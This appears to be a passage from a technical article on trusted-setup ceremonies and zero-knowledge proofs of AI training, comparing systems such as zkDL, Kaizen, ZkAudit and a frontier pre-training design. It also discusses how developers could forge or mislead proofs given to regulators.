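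Wrapping reduces the number of ceremonies. The Groth16 circuit only checks a STARK, so a developer can change its training recipe without a new second phase. RISC Zero also passes the wrapper an identifier for its list of approved recursion programs as a public value, so the company can update its RISC-V prover without another ceremony. But one leaked secret would compromise the wrapped proofs of every program.

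Succinct has increased the number of contributors to the trusted setup for its Groth16 wrapper from seven to 18. Twelve of the contributors listed for Hypercube come from seven other companies, including Coinbase and Polygon, so one employer could no longer ask everyone to keep their secrets instead of deleting them.

A regulator could avoid the ceremony by asking for the STARK instead of the wrapped proof, but this can reduce the developer's privacy. Succinct states that SP1's individual STARK proofs are not zero knowledge, although its Groth16 and PLONK wrappers are. In an unmasked STARK, each query reveals a weighted sum of the entries in each column of the table. A hundred such sums are too few to reveal a column with a million weights, but someone who has guessed the whole column can use them to confirm the guess. Designers can hide the entries by mixing in random values, which adds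 some overhead.

RISC Zero's system is meant to hide all inputs, but the company hasn't written a mathematical proof that it does, and it advises users with critical privacy needs to be cautious. Its first-stage proofs also reveal how long the program ran, unless the recursion prover processes them. With any proof system, whoever runs the prover sees the data, so a developer that rents a proving service reveals its secrets to that service.

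Dropping the wrapper also doesn't guarantee safety from quantum computers. Even before any wrapping, SP1 Hypercube's memory check relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute on an elliptic curve. Succinct estimates at least 100 bits of security against known attacks, but Shor's algorithm would break that curve as well.

A developer can give the regulator the STARK under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the wrapper. It can instead wrap the STARK in a second transparent proof that masks the data, which makes a larger proof but needs no ceremony. A developer that chooses a Groth16 wrapper can still keep the inner proof. If the ceremony is later doubted, the inner proof can support the same claim without relying on the ceremony's contributors.

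## The setups behind existing proofs of training

Most builders of proofs of training have chosen a proof system for its speed, and that choice has determined the setup. Some of these systems need a trusted setup ceremony, others need only points generated by hashing, and at least one has a version of each kind.

### From logistic regression to neural networks

In 2023 Garg and colleagues proved the full claim in their definition for a logistic regression model, which predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitments take an hour, the proof 10 minutes and verification 30 seconds. The proof is 350 megabytes. According to Peng and colleagues, Garg's protocol handles arithmetic and non-arithmetic operations separately, so the proof grows with the number of training examples but not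 with the number of inputs in each. Garg's definition doesn't specify the setup, so a regulator has to look at the parameters in the software to see which setup was used.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) moved on to neural networks in *zkDL*. These contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't be expressed directly as additions and multiplications. In zkDL, the developer commits to the absolute value of each number and to a bit that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. For −3, these are 3 and 0. The verifier's checks then use only additions and multiplications: 3 · (2·0 − 1) = −3 recovers the input, 3 · 0 = 0 gives the output, and multiplying the incoming gradient by 0 gives the gradient that training passes back.

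These commitments split the computation at every ReLU, so the prover no longer has to follow the order of training. It can prove the same operation from many layers and steps at once. For an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and 64 images per step, Sun and colleagues report less than a second of proving per update. Peng and colleagues report tens of seconds for a network of that size.

The method of Sun and colleagues requires commitments to data from every layer at every training step. They use Hyrax, which needs no trusted setup. Its commitments grow with the square root of the data's size, so a commitment to 10,000 stacked arrays is only 100 times as large as a commitment to one.

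In a long run, a separate proof for each step would leave the regulator with thousands of proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, a system in which each new proof also covers the one before it. The final proof covers the whole run, and the developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. However long the run, the final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check. But proving one step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, takes 15 minutes with 16 images per step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

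Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that a prover can merge. Some schemes with this property have setup secrets and others don't, so the property alone doesn't show whether someone could hold a trapdoor. The proof's size suggests hash-based commitments, since KZG openings are much smaller, but a regulator should check the parameters.

### One system with two setups

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) criticized zkDL and Kaizen for leaving out the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. The paper's system, ZkAudit, includes it. ZkAudit proves training one batch at a time and can then prove answers to questions about the same committed data and weights, such as whether the training set contains images similar to a copyright holder's.

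ZkAudit takes between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, to prove one training step on a single image for MobileNet v2, a classifier with about 3.5 million weights. Each proof is 9 kilobytes and takes about 10 milliseconds to check. (Liang and colleagues list 6 milliseconds, which is the figure for ZkAudit's much smaller recommender model.) One of the test datasets has 15,557 pictures of skin conditions, and at the slowest rate a single machine would need 59 days to prove one pass through them. The ZkAudit team reduced costs by using smaller models and lower precision, and estimated that a developer could prove a complete fine-tuning run for as little as $282 while staying within one percentage point of normal accuracy.

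ZkAudit runs on halo2, Zcash's proof software, which supports two kinds of commitment. One is the inner-product argument, the halving method behind Bulletproofs, which needs no trusted setup. The other is KZG, which does need one. For KZG, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose using a string from the Perpetual Powers of Tau ceremony, which had more than 75 participants at the time. The same string works for every training program and audit question up to the size limit.

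The paper describes ZkAudit as free of "any assumptions of trust", which fits the inner-product version. In the KZG version, the regulator trusts that at least one of those participants deleted their secret. The reported verification time suggests that the experiments used KZG, because an inner-product verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. RISC Zero uses a file from the same ceremony, with 54 contributors. If all 54 had colluded, they could forge RISC Zero's proofs, but they would still lack the secrets that later participants added to ZkAudit's string.

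Answering an audit question also requires proving that the weights are the committed ones. ZkAudit does this by hashing the weights again inside the proof, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Artemis, a method from 2024, reduces that computation and works with any polynomial commitment that lets people add committed values together, so a developer can use it without KZG.

### Language models

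Researchers have since extended proofs of training to recurrent networks, with SUMMER, and to boosted decision trees, with ZKBoost. Language models are harder because of their size. *VeriLoRA* (2025), by Guofu Liao and colleagues, covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for one batch. Proving one such step for a model with 13 billion weights takes about 250 seconds on a single graphics processor. *VeriLoRA* defines its polynomial commitment in general terms that allow key generation to be either transparent or secret, so here too a regulator has to check the actual parameters to see which was used.

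Other recent work clearly depends on setup secrets. *ZKPROV* (2025) deals with the origin of a language model's training data, which must be signed. It uses KZG commitments, so a developer that ran the setup alone could forge openings of those commitments. A 2026 design for linear and logistic regression lets a bank publish a commitment to the records it has authorized for training. The trainer proves each gradient step and shows whether each example belongs to the authorized set. The gradient proof uses a multivariate version of KZG, which also needs a structured reference string.

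Liang and colleagues published zkLLMPoT in October 2026. They avoid the cost of proving training steps by proving something else:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the architecture and on a score, such as the model's average error in predicting the next word.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor picks test texts, which the developer could not have known when it committed.
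4. The developer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those texts.

The proof covers one forward pass over the test texts, so proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds, after a one-time commitment that takes 138 to 206 seconds. The proof is 17 to 20 megabytes, and verifying it takes less than half a second. At 13 billion weights, proving takes an estimated 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues got these times by measuring the parts of the computation separately on synthetic data and adding them up, so a complete proof could take longer.

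The zkLLMPoT paper's title calls the system a proof of training, and the paper compares its times with Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, but the two systems prove different claims. An accepted zkLLMPoT proof shows how well a model performs on certain texts. It does not verify the data, number of steps or computing power used to train the model, so a developer that had copied another company's weights would pass. The system would therefore help a regulator check a claimed capability, but not enforce a limit on training compute.

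Like zkDL, zkLLMPoT uses Pedersen commitments in Hyrax's layout. It runs on BLS12-381, the curve used in Ethereum's KZG ceremony, but uses no structured reference string. The zkDL and zkLLMPoT papers both describe a setup that samples random curve points. An auditor would still have to check that the software derives these points from a public phrase, because a developer that chose them itself could open its commitments to different weights.

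| System | What an accepted proof shows | Largest neural or other model | Proving time | Setup for the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Committed data and algorithm give the committed model | About 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit | Left open by the definition |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Training steps followed the agreed rule | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step | None (Hyrax) |
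| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | All steps so far followed the rule | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step | Depends on the commitment scheme |
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | Each step followed the rule, and an audit answer is correct | 3.5 million weights | 48 to 328 seconds per image | Public ceremony (KZG) or none (inner-product argument) |
| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | One fine-tuning step followed the rule | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step | Depends on the commitment scheme |
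| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues, 2026 | The committed model gets a stated score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, estimated | None (Hyrax) |

Avoiding a ceremony costs proof size, as the 9 kilobytes of a ZkAudit proof and the 17 megabytes of a zkLLMPoT proof show.

### A design for frontier pre-training

None of these systems comes close to the scale of a frontier pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that checks random samples of the run instead of all of it.

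The design also handles the floating-point numbers used in real training, whereas earlier systems convert training to whole numbers. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The proof has to reproduce the hardware's rounding exactly, so the developer has to make the hardware add in a fixed order. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight graphics processors, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

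Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training step. During the run, its processors compute Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain of hashes. The developer could invent roots for a run that never happened, so the auditor also installs devices that hash the traffic on the cables between the machines.

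After the auditor signs a stretch of the chain, it reveals a random seed that determines which steps and numbers to check. The auditor commits to the seed beforehand, so it can't change the seed later and the developer can't learn it early. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats each chosen step on ordinary hardware, and proves that the sampled numbers match the published roots and follow from one another. The developer produces this proof with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system such as RISC Zero's that can prove ordinary programs ran correctly.

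In Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, one typical matrix multiplication produces an array of 2,048 by 16,384 numbers. Computing each of these 33.5 million numbers takes 16,384 multiply-add operations, and checking each operation requires about 90 constraints. Checking the whole array would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. The design checks a sample of 4,605 numbers, which takes about 7 × 10⁹ constraints. If at least 1% of the array is wrong, the sample will almost certainly include an error.

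Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof for one sampled step, covering the forward and backward passes through all 126 layers, needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. It would take 1,024 graphics processors about seven hours and cost around $14,000. They suggest ten such proofs during a run of 100,000 steps, along with thousands of cheaper checks on single operations and layers. All the proofs together would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Storing data, hashing and fixing the order of additions would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

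These figures are mostly calculated. They assume each processor handles a million constraints per second, and the figure of 90 constraints could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working prototype is about 36 months away. The riskiest item is a proof of the backward pass with real floating-point arithmetic, which they say nobody had produced for a full language model. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, or reinforcement learning after pre-training. Both are important for current frontier models.

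The virtual machine combines the proofs for the individual layers into a single STARK of about 200 kilobytes, which needs no ceremony. Groth16 appears only in the security appendix, as an optional outer wrapper. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the wrapper can't make up for weaknesses in the proofs inside it. They make no security claim for protocols that share a reference string, although a shared string is the main advantage of a wrapper.

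The same appendix gives a more general definition of training verification, in which the prover publishes the reference string. With Groth16 or KZG, that would let the developer, as the prover, forge proofs.

### Why the developer would not use Groth16 for the training itself

Groth16 would give a much smaller proof, but its reference string has to be as long as the circuit. The table compares these sizes.

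| | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Largest circuit for the first-phase file that RISC Zero used | 2²³, or 8.4 million |
| Largest circuit for the full Perpetual Powers of Tau string | 2²⁸, or 268 million |
| One sampled training step at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| The same step with every number checked | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ |

One sampled training step is about three million times too large for RISC Zero's file and nearly 100,000 times too large for the full string. If the step has about as many values as constraints, its setup parameters would take up roughly 4 petabytes by Groth's count. At the speed of RISC Zero's second phase, a single contribution to the setup would take more than 50 years.

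The comparison is rough because the two systems count different kinds of constraint. The virtual machine works with numbers of about 31 bits, while Groth16 on BN254 works with 254-bit numbers. A circuit written specially for Groth16 might need fewer constraints, but it would have to use about 100,000 times fewer to fit even the longest string.

A developer could try to get around the limit by cutting the step into pieces. Three million pieces would give three million proofs, which would take about an hour to check. The proofs would total about 400 megabytes, compared with 200 kilobytes for the STARK. The developer would also have to commit to the values that pass between the pieces and check those commitments inside the circuits, which adds constraints. Each kind of piece would need its own second phase.

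Groth16 would also expose the model's design, because checking a Groth16 key requires the circuit, and a circuit for one training recipe reveals the architecture. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the public program is a general checker, and the architecture is one of its private inputs. The regulator sees only a hash of the specification. Adding a layer or changing the learning rate changes the specification but not the checker.

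A wrapper avoids these problems because its circuit only checks a STARK, and that check takes the same amount of work whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. RISC Zero's wrapper fits within 2²³ constraints, so one ceremony can serve every model.

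## What a compromised setup would do to a claim about training

A regulator that checks only a Groth16 wrapper relies on the people who made the wrapper's reference string. If the developer holds the setup secrets, it can produce a proof that passes the check for any public statement about its training run. Whether anyone catches a false one then depends on what other evidence the regulator has collected.

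The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is a good test case because its claims are specific. Before the run, the developer publishes limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Each proof of a sampled step includes a running total, and the checker program inside the virtual machine rejects any step that would push the total over the limit. The developer also makes a "genesis" proof of one full training step, using examples the auditor picks at random after the developer publishes its commitments. A forger can skip all this and write any total into the statement. If the developer folds its proofs into a single certificate for the whole run, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes, a forger needs to forge only that certificate.

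### A claim that compute stayed under a threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ and reports 9 × 10²⁴. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to hide the difference and give a check for each. Only some of these checks still work when the developer can forge proofs.

| Hidden compute | How the auditor would notice | If the developer can forge proofs |
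|---|---|---|
| Wider layers than declared | The genesis proof fails because the committed weights have the wrong shape | The check fails |
| More layers than declared | Gradients don't fit the declared depth, and the machines exchange more data | Only the traffic check works |
| More data than declared | Sampled batches aren't in the committed dataset | The check fails |
| More steps than declared | Devices on the network cables count more rounds of communication than declared steps | The check works and needs no proof |

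An auditor can check for extra training data by sampling batches. If the developer trains on α times the declared data, each sampled batch comes from the declared data with probability 1/α, so Q samples all miss the fraud with probability 1/α^Q. Two samples catch a developer who used ten times the declared data 99% of the time. Reaching the same probability takes seven samples if the developer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more. But the developer answers each challenge with a proof, so a developer who can forge proofs because the setup was compromised can pass every challenge.

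Counting steps is more robust, because a developer that hid extra compute by tripling the number of steps would produce three times as many rounds of communication as it declared. Traffic volume is harder to use because the expected volume depends on the model's private specification, so the developer would have to disclose at least the number of layers and weights.

A developer could also do the extra training on a second cluster where the auditor has no devices, and even a genuine proof would not reveal this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, and suggest power sensors, records of who owns each chip, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. A regulator that enforces a compute limit needs such evidence anyway, and none of it depends on a reference string. But sensor estimates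 are rough, so a forged proof would be most useful for hiding a small breach of the limit.

### A claim that only committed data were used

A developer that commits to a clean dataset but trains on pirated books uses the same number of steps, power and network traffic as one that trains on the clean dataset, so none of these measurements would show a discrepancy.

The devices on the cables also record hashes of the traffic's contents. In the version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyze, the hash uses a key that the auditor doesn't have, because an auditor with the key could test guesses about the developer's data. The comparison between traffic and commitments therefore takes place inside the proof, and someone who can forge the proof can skip it.

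The commitments remain binding, and the auditor can test them by having the developer replay a training step. The developer loads the stored weights and the declared batch, repeats the step, and compares the hash of the result with the one it published during training. If the original step used undeclared pirated books, the hashes won't match. The auditor needs to know the replay was genuine, so Baker and colleagues suggest running it on a small computing cluster that both sides secure. The auditor supplies the machines, and the developer controls what information leaves the room.

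Statistical tests are a weaker option. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which models performed unusually well on the data they had seen most recently, so an auditor could check whether a stored copy of the model does the same on its supposed latest batch. Liu and Sharma object in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that a model can pass this check even if it also trained on undeclared data.

Liu and Sharma's own method records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step in a hash chain and replays a random selection of steps. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version needs no ceremony, but it relies on the developer being unable to copy or modify a scrambled program that signs the chain and runs on the developer's own machines.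 A ceremony contributor can erase their secret, but this program has to keep running where the developer can attack it. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a stronger form of attestation, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and a Groth16 wrapper around its output would bring back the setup risk.

### A claim that a required training phase took place

Suppose a law requires a final phase that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer with the setup secrets could skip that phase, invent the hashes and forge the proof. If the developer ran nothing, the devices on the cables would record no traffic during the supposed phase, so a careful developer would run the right number of steps on meaningless data. The regulator could still test the committed model's behavior, and a model that readily gives dangerous answers would be evidence against the claim that it went through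 the required training.

Some required procedures don't change a model's behavior in ways that are easy to test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions proofs that a developer limited each example's influence on the model and added random noise at every step, which protects the privacy of the people in the data. An auditor could try to extract personal records from the finished model, but failing to extract any would be only weak evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

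Baker and colleagues point out that a rule requiring some computation is easier to verify than a rule forbidding it, because the verifier only has to check the declared work, not search for hidden chips. A regulator might therefore collect no evidence besides the proof. Of the three claims, a setup compromise damages this one most.

The developer's staff are also a source of evidence for all three claims. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. One person can use a stolen secret, but many people would know that the training had not happened as claimed. Baker and colleagues warn that fewer people may know as AI systems take over engineering work.

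### The error bound with and without a sound setup

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that their protocol accepts a false training record. It adds up the ways in which a false record could pass. In their example, the auditor samples 1,000 steps and the developer has falsified 1% of all steps. Each sampled step is honest with probability 0.99, so the auditor misses every falsified step with probability

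0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 23,000. They treat this as the largest term.

| How a false record could pass | Normal size of the term | With a compromised wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| The developer opens a commitment to a different value | Negligible | Negligible |
| Checks within a sampled step miss the wrong numbers | Much smaller than the next term | The same |
| The auditor samples no falsified step | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
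| The verifier accepts a proof of a false statement | 1,001 × 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 10⁻²⁶ | 1,001 × 1 = 1,001 |
| The developer predicts the auditor's random seed, or the auditor changes it | Negligible | Negligible |

The factor of 1,001 counts the genesis proof and the 1,000 step proofs, and 2⁻⁹⁶ reflects RISC Zero's estimate of 96 bits of security. If the auditor checks only wrappers and the developer can forge them, the error for each proof is 1. The limit then exceeds 1,001, which is useless because a probability can't be greater than 1. Folding everything into one proof would reduce the term only to 1, which is still useless. Sampling more steps doesn't help, because the developer can forge a proof for every step the auditor picks.

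The normal guarantee also has limits. If the developer falsifies only 0.1% of the steps, the auditor misses all of them 37% of the time. A single false step among 100,000 escapes 99% of the time. Achieving the 1 in 23,000 figure would cost about $14 million, because it requires proving 1,000 full steps. The $326,000 plan includes only ten full steps, and checking those alone would miss a 1% fraud 90% of the time, so the plan also relies on thousands of partial checks.

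If the auditor checks the inner STARK directly, the check doesn't depend on any setup secrets. The error for each proof returns to about 2⁻⁹⁶ and the overall limit to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The auditor must also confirm that the STARK and the wrapper refer to the same commitments, step and running total, because otherwise the developer could submit a genuine STARK for a smaller run.

An honest developer needs a STARK to make the wrapper, but a forger doesn't. A rule that developers must keep these inner proofs would therefore make a missing proof suspicious. Storing 1,001 proofs of 200 kilobytes each takes only about 200 megabytes. Making them again later would require the stored weights for the sampled steps. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which steps the auditor will pick, it would have to keep 810 gigabytes for each of 100,000 steps, or 81 petabytes in total, unless it could replay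 the run exactly from saved checkpoints.

If a developer can't produce an inner proof, the regulator has reason to suspect fraud but no proof of it. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious activity, then using more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demanding a pause. Here, the investigation could consist of replaying the sampled steps on a jointly secured cluster.

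### Who should make the parameters

A string that the developer makes alone is worthless as evidence to anyone else.

*Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (2021) notes that a service that checks its users' proofs has no reason to deceive itself when it makes its own reference string. The same is true of a training auditor, but others who rely on its verdicts would still have to trust it. The auditor might forge a proof to help a favored company, or a thief could steal the setup secrets and sell them to the developer.

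A setup run by a consortium of developers is less risky, but not safe enough. Competitors have reasons to expose each other, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation. The group needs at least one contributor whom a forged proof would hurt, such as the regulator.

Some proposals rely too heavily on making the setup public. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a framework for auditing AI systems, treats the operator of a KZG or Groth16 setup as trusted only if the public can observe the ceremony, and it records which ceremony each proof relied on. Observers can't see whether contributors kept copies of their secrets, though the record would help investigators find the affected proofs after a leak. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) recommends publishing hashes of the transcript and building the verification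 key into the verifier's software. These measures stop someone from swapping the key but don't stop contributors from colluding.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other, and they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) offers a model for the setup. In its scheme, the treaty parties turn the treaty's rules into circuits and agree on public parameters, including the reference string, before they exchange any data. For each movement or repair of a warhead, the owner sends a commitment and a short proof that it followed the rules. At agreed intervals, each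 side can also make the other open selected commitments. Those openings use only hashes, so they would still work if the proofs had become forgeable.

If every state that relies on the proofs contributes to both phases of the setup, each one only has to trust its own contribution. A state that agrees to the string without helping to make it isn't protected.

This rule is harder to apply when another state joins later. *Incorporating Zero-Knowledge Succinct Non-interactive Argument of Knowledge for Blockchain-based Identity Management* (2023) notes that only a minority of contributors need to be honest, but a newcomer can't tell whether any of the original contributors were. With a universal string, the newcomer can add its own randomness and ask everyone to adopt new verification keys. With Groth16, contributing only to the second phase would not protect it, because the founders might know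 τ. It would also have to contribute to the first phase, and the group would have to rerun the second. Old proofs would still use the old string, but developers that had kept their inner proofs could wrap them again under the new one without repeating any training.

The rule also assumes that a state can trust its own equipment. Suppose two states run a ceremony, and the first keeps its own secret and steals the second's by hacking its computer. The first state can then forge proofs, while the second believes that its own contribution guarantees security. Baker and colleagues describe the poor record of secure hardware. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Each state should therefore make several contributions on different machines.

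Baker and colleagues give partly the opposite advice for network monitors. They recommend that all parties use the same simple, open design, perhaps one they develop together, because each side must be sure the other's devices don't spy on it. In a ceremony, public tests expose a malformed contribution, so contributors can use different equipment and avoid shared flaws.

Instead of holding a joint ceremony, each state could also make its own string for the wrapper circuit. The developer would check each string for malformed points and produce one wrapper per state. The wrapper circuit is tiny compared with the proof of a training step, so a few extra wrappers would add little work. A new member could make its own string without affecting the others. In a two-state agreement, this is no riskier than a joint ceremony, where a hostile partner would already know its own share and need to breach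 only the other state. Countries that trust neither state would still benefit from a joint ceremony with many contributors.

The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose rely on chips, monitoring devices and people, not on zero-knowledge proofs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the earlier report estimated that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A leaked setup secret would not cause a treaty based on the six layers to fail. But Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest goal, so if a proof were the only evidence for some goal, its setup would be a weak point of the whole treaty.

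### Misleading proofs that need no secret

A developer can also mislead a regulator with a genuine proof. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who picks the random seed can bias the model while following the training procedure exactly. Suppose a lender's model passes a fairness test by luck for 5% of seeds. A lender that tries 100 seeds has a 99.4% chance of finding one that passes, and it can then prove truthfully that this seed produced the model.

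Tan and colleagues propose proving instead that the model is close to the mathematically best one for the committed data. The seed then hardly matters, and the size of the proved statement doesn't grow with the number of training steps. The method works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. For neural networks, which don't meet this condition, the auditor can supply the randomness. Baker and colleagues list verifiably random starting weights and data order among the checks on a training record, and note that a random data order isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

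In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the training seed is part of the developer's private specification. A planned upgrade would prove that the starting weights came from an approved random procedure. Until that is added, the developer can hide the compute used to train an earlier model by starting from its weights.

Exploiting a flaw in the proved program is more like a forgery, as happened with Google's proof about its quantum circuits. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, published in April 2026, describes how the security firm made a "better" proof that passed under Google's original verification key. Google's program lacked some safety checks on the private input, and a crafted input made it miscount. The resulting proof showed zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used about six million, while Google's own circuits need 2.1 million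 and 2.7 million. Google has fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

A training checker that keeps a running total of operations could have the same sort of bug. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use one public checker program for every model, which lets many people review it but means one flaw affects every developer's proofs. Inner proofs don't help, because the STARK correctly shows that the faulty program accepted its input. The developer would have to run the repaired program on the original private data, so the regulator should require the developer to keep those data too.

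| Route to a misleading proof | What the developer needs | Is the proved statement true? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup secrets | The combined secret from either phase | No | The inner proof |
| Flaw in the checker program | Knowledge of the flaw | Only that the faulty program accepted the input | A repaired program run on the same private data |
| Favorable seed | Enough computing power to try many seeds | Yes | Randomness supplied by the auditor |
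| Undeclared starting weights | An earlier model | Yes | Proof that the weights came from a random seed |

For most developers, a program flaw is probably easier to exploit than a well-run ceremony, because it doesn't require accomplices. The public record supports this, since the flaws at Veil Cash, Foom and Zcash's Orchard pool, and in Google's program, all came from mistakes in software or deployment. But forgeries made with stolen secrets would be missing from that record. Outsiders can also find and repair a flaw in a public program, but they can't find a contributor's hidden copy of a secret.

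### Whether to use a trusted setup at all

Supporters of ceremonies can argue that the risk is small because a forger needs the secrets of every contributor to a phase. One ceremony can also serve every model, and the wrapper is tiny and, in SP1, provides the zero knowledge that the inner proofs lack. For the authorship paper's circuit, PLONK proofs take about 25 milliseconds to verify, compared with 8.2 for Groth16. The paper suggests that verification time could become the main burden for organizations that check at least 10,000 proofs a day.

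A training regulator has no such volume and could download and check 1,001 STARKs within minutes. The ceremony mainly benefits audiences with less capacity, such as blockchains or members of the public with phones. The privacy argument is stronger, but a developer can mask the STARK instead, with some extra overhead.

Opponents of trusted setups can argue that no one can show that a secret is gone. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) recommends transparent setups where auditability and long-term trust matter most, and notes that they often mean larger proofs and more work for the prover. The doubt also hurts honest developers, because a government that wants to reject a rival's genuine proof can always say that the ceremony was rigged, and the rival can't refute this with the wrapper alone. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues,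 the developer has to make the STARK anyway, so leaving out the wrapper saves work.

Transparent proofs need no trusted setup, but they raise other doubts, such as whether the unproven conjectures behind many FRI systems hold. A government that wanted to reject a proof could cite those doubts instead, although it would then have to make a mathematical argument that others could check. Transparent proofs also don't protect against a faulty checker program, a seed chosen for a favorable result, or undeclared starting weights.
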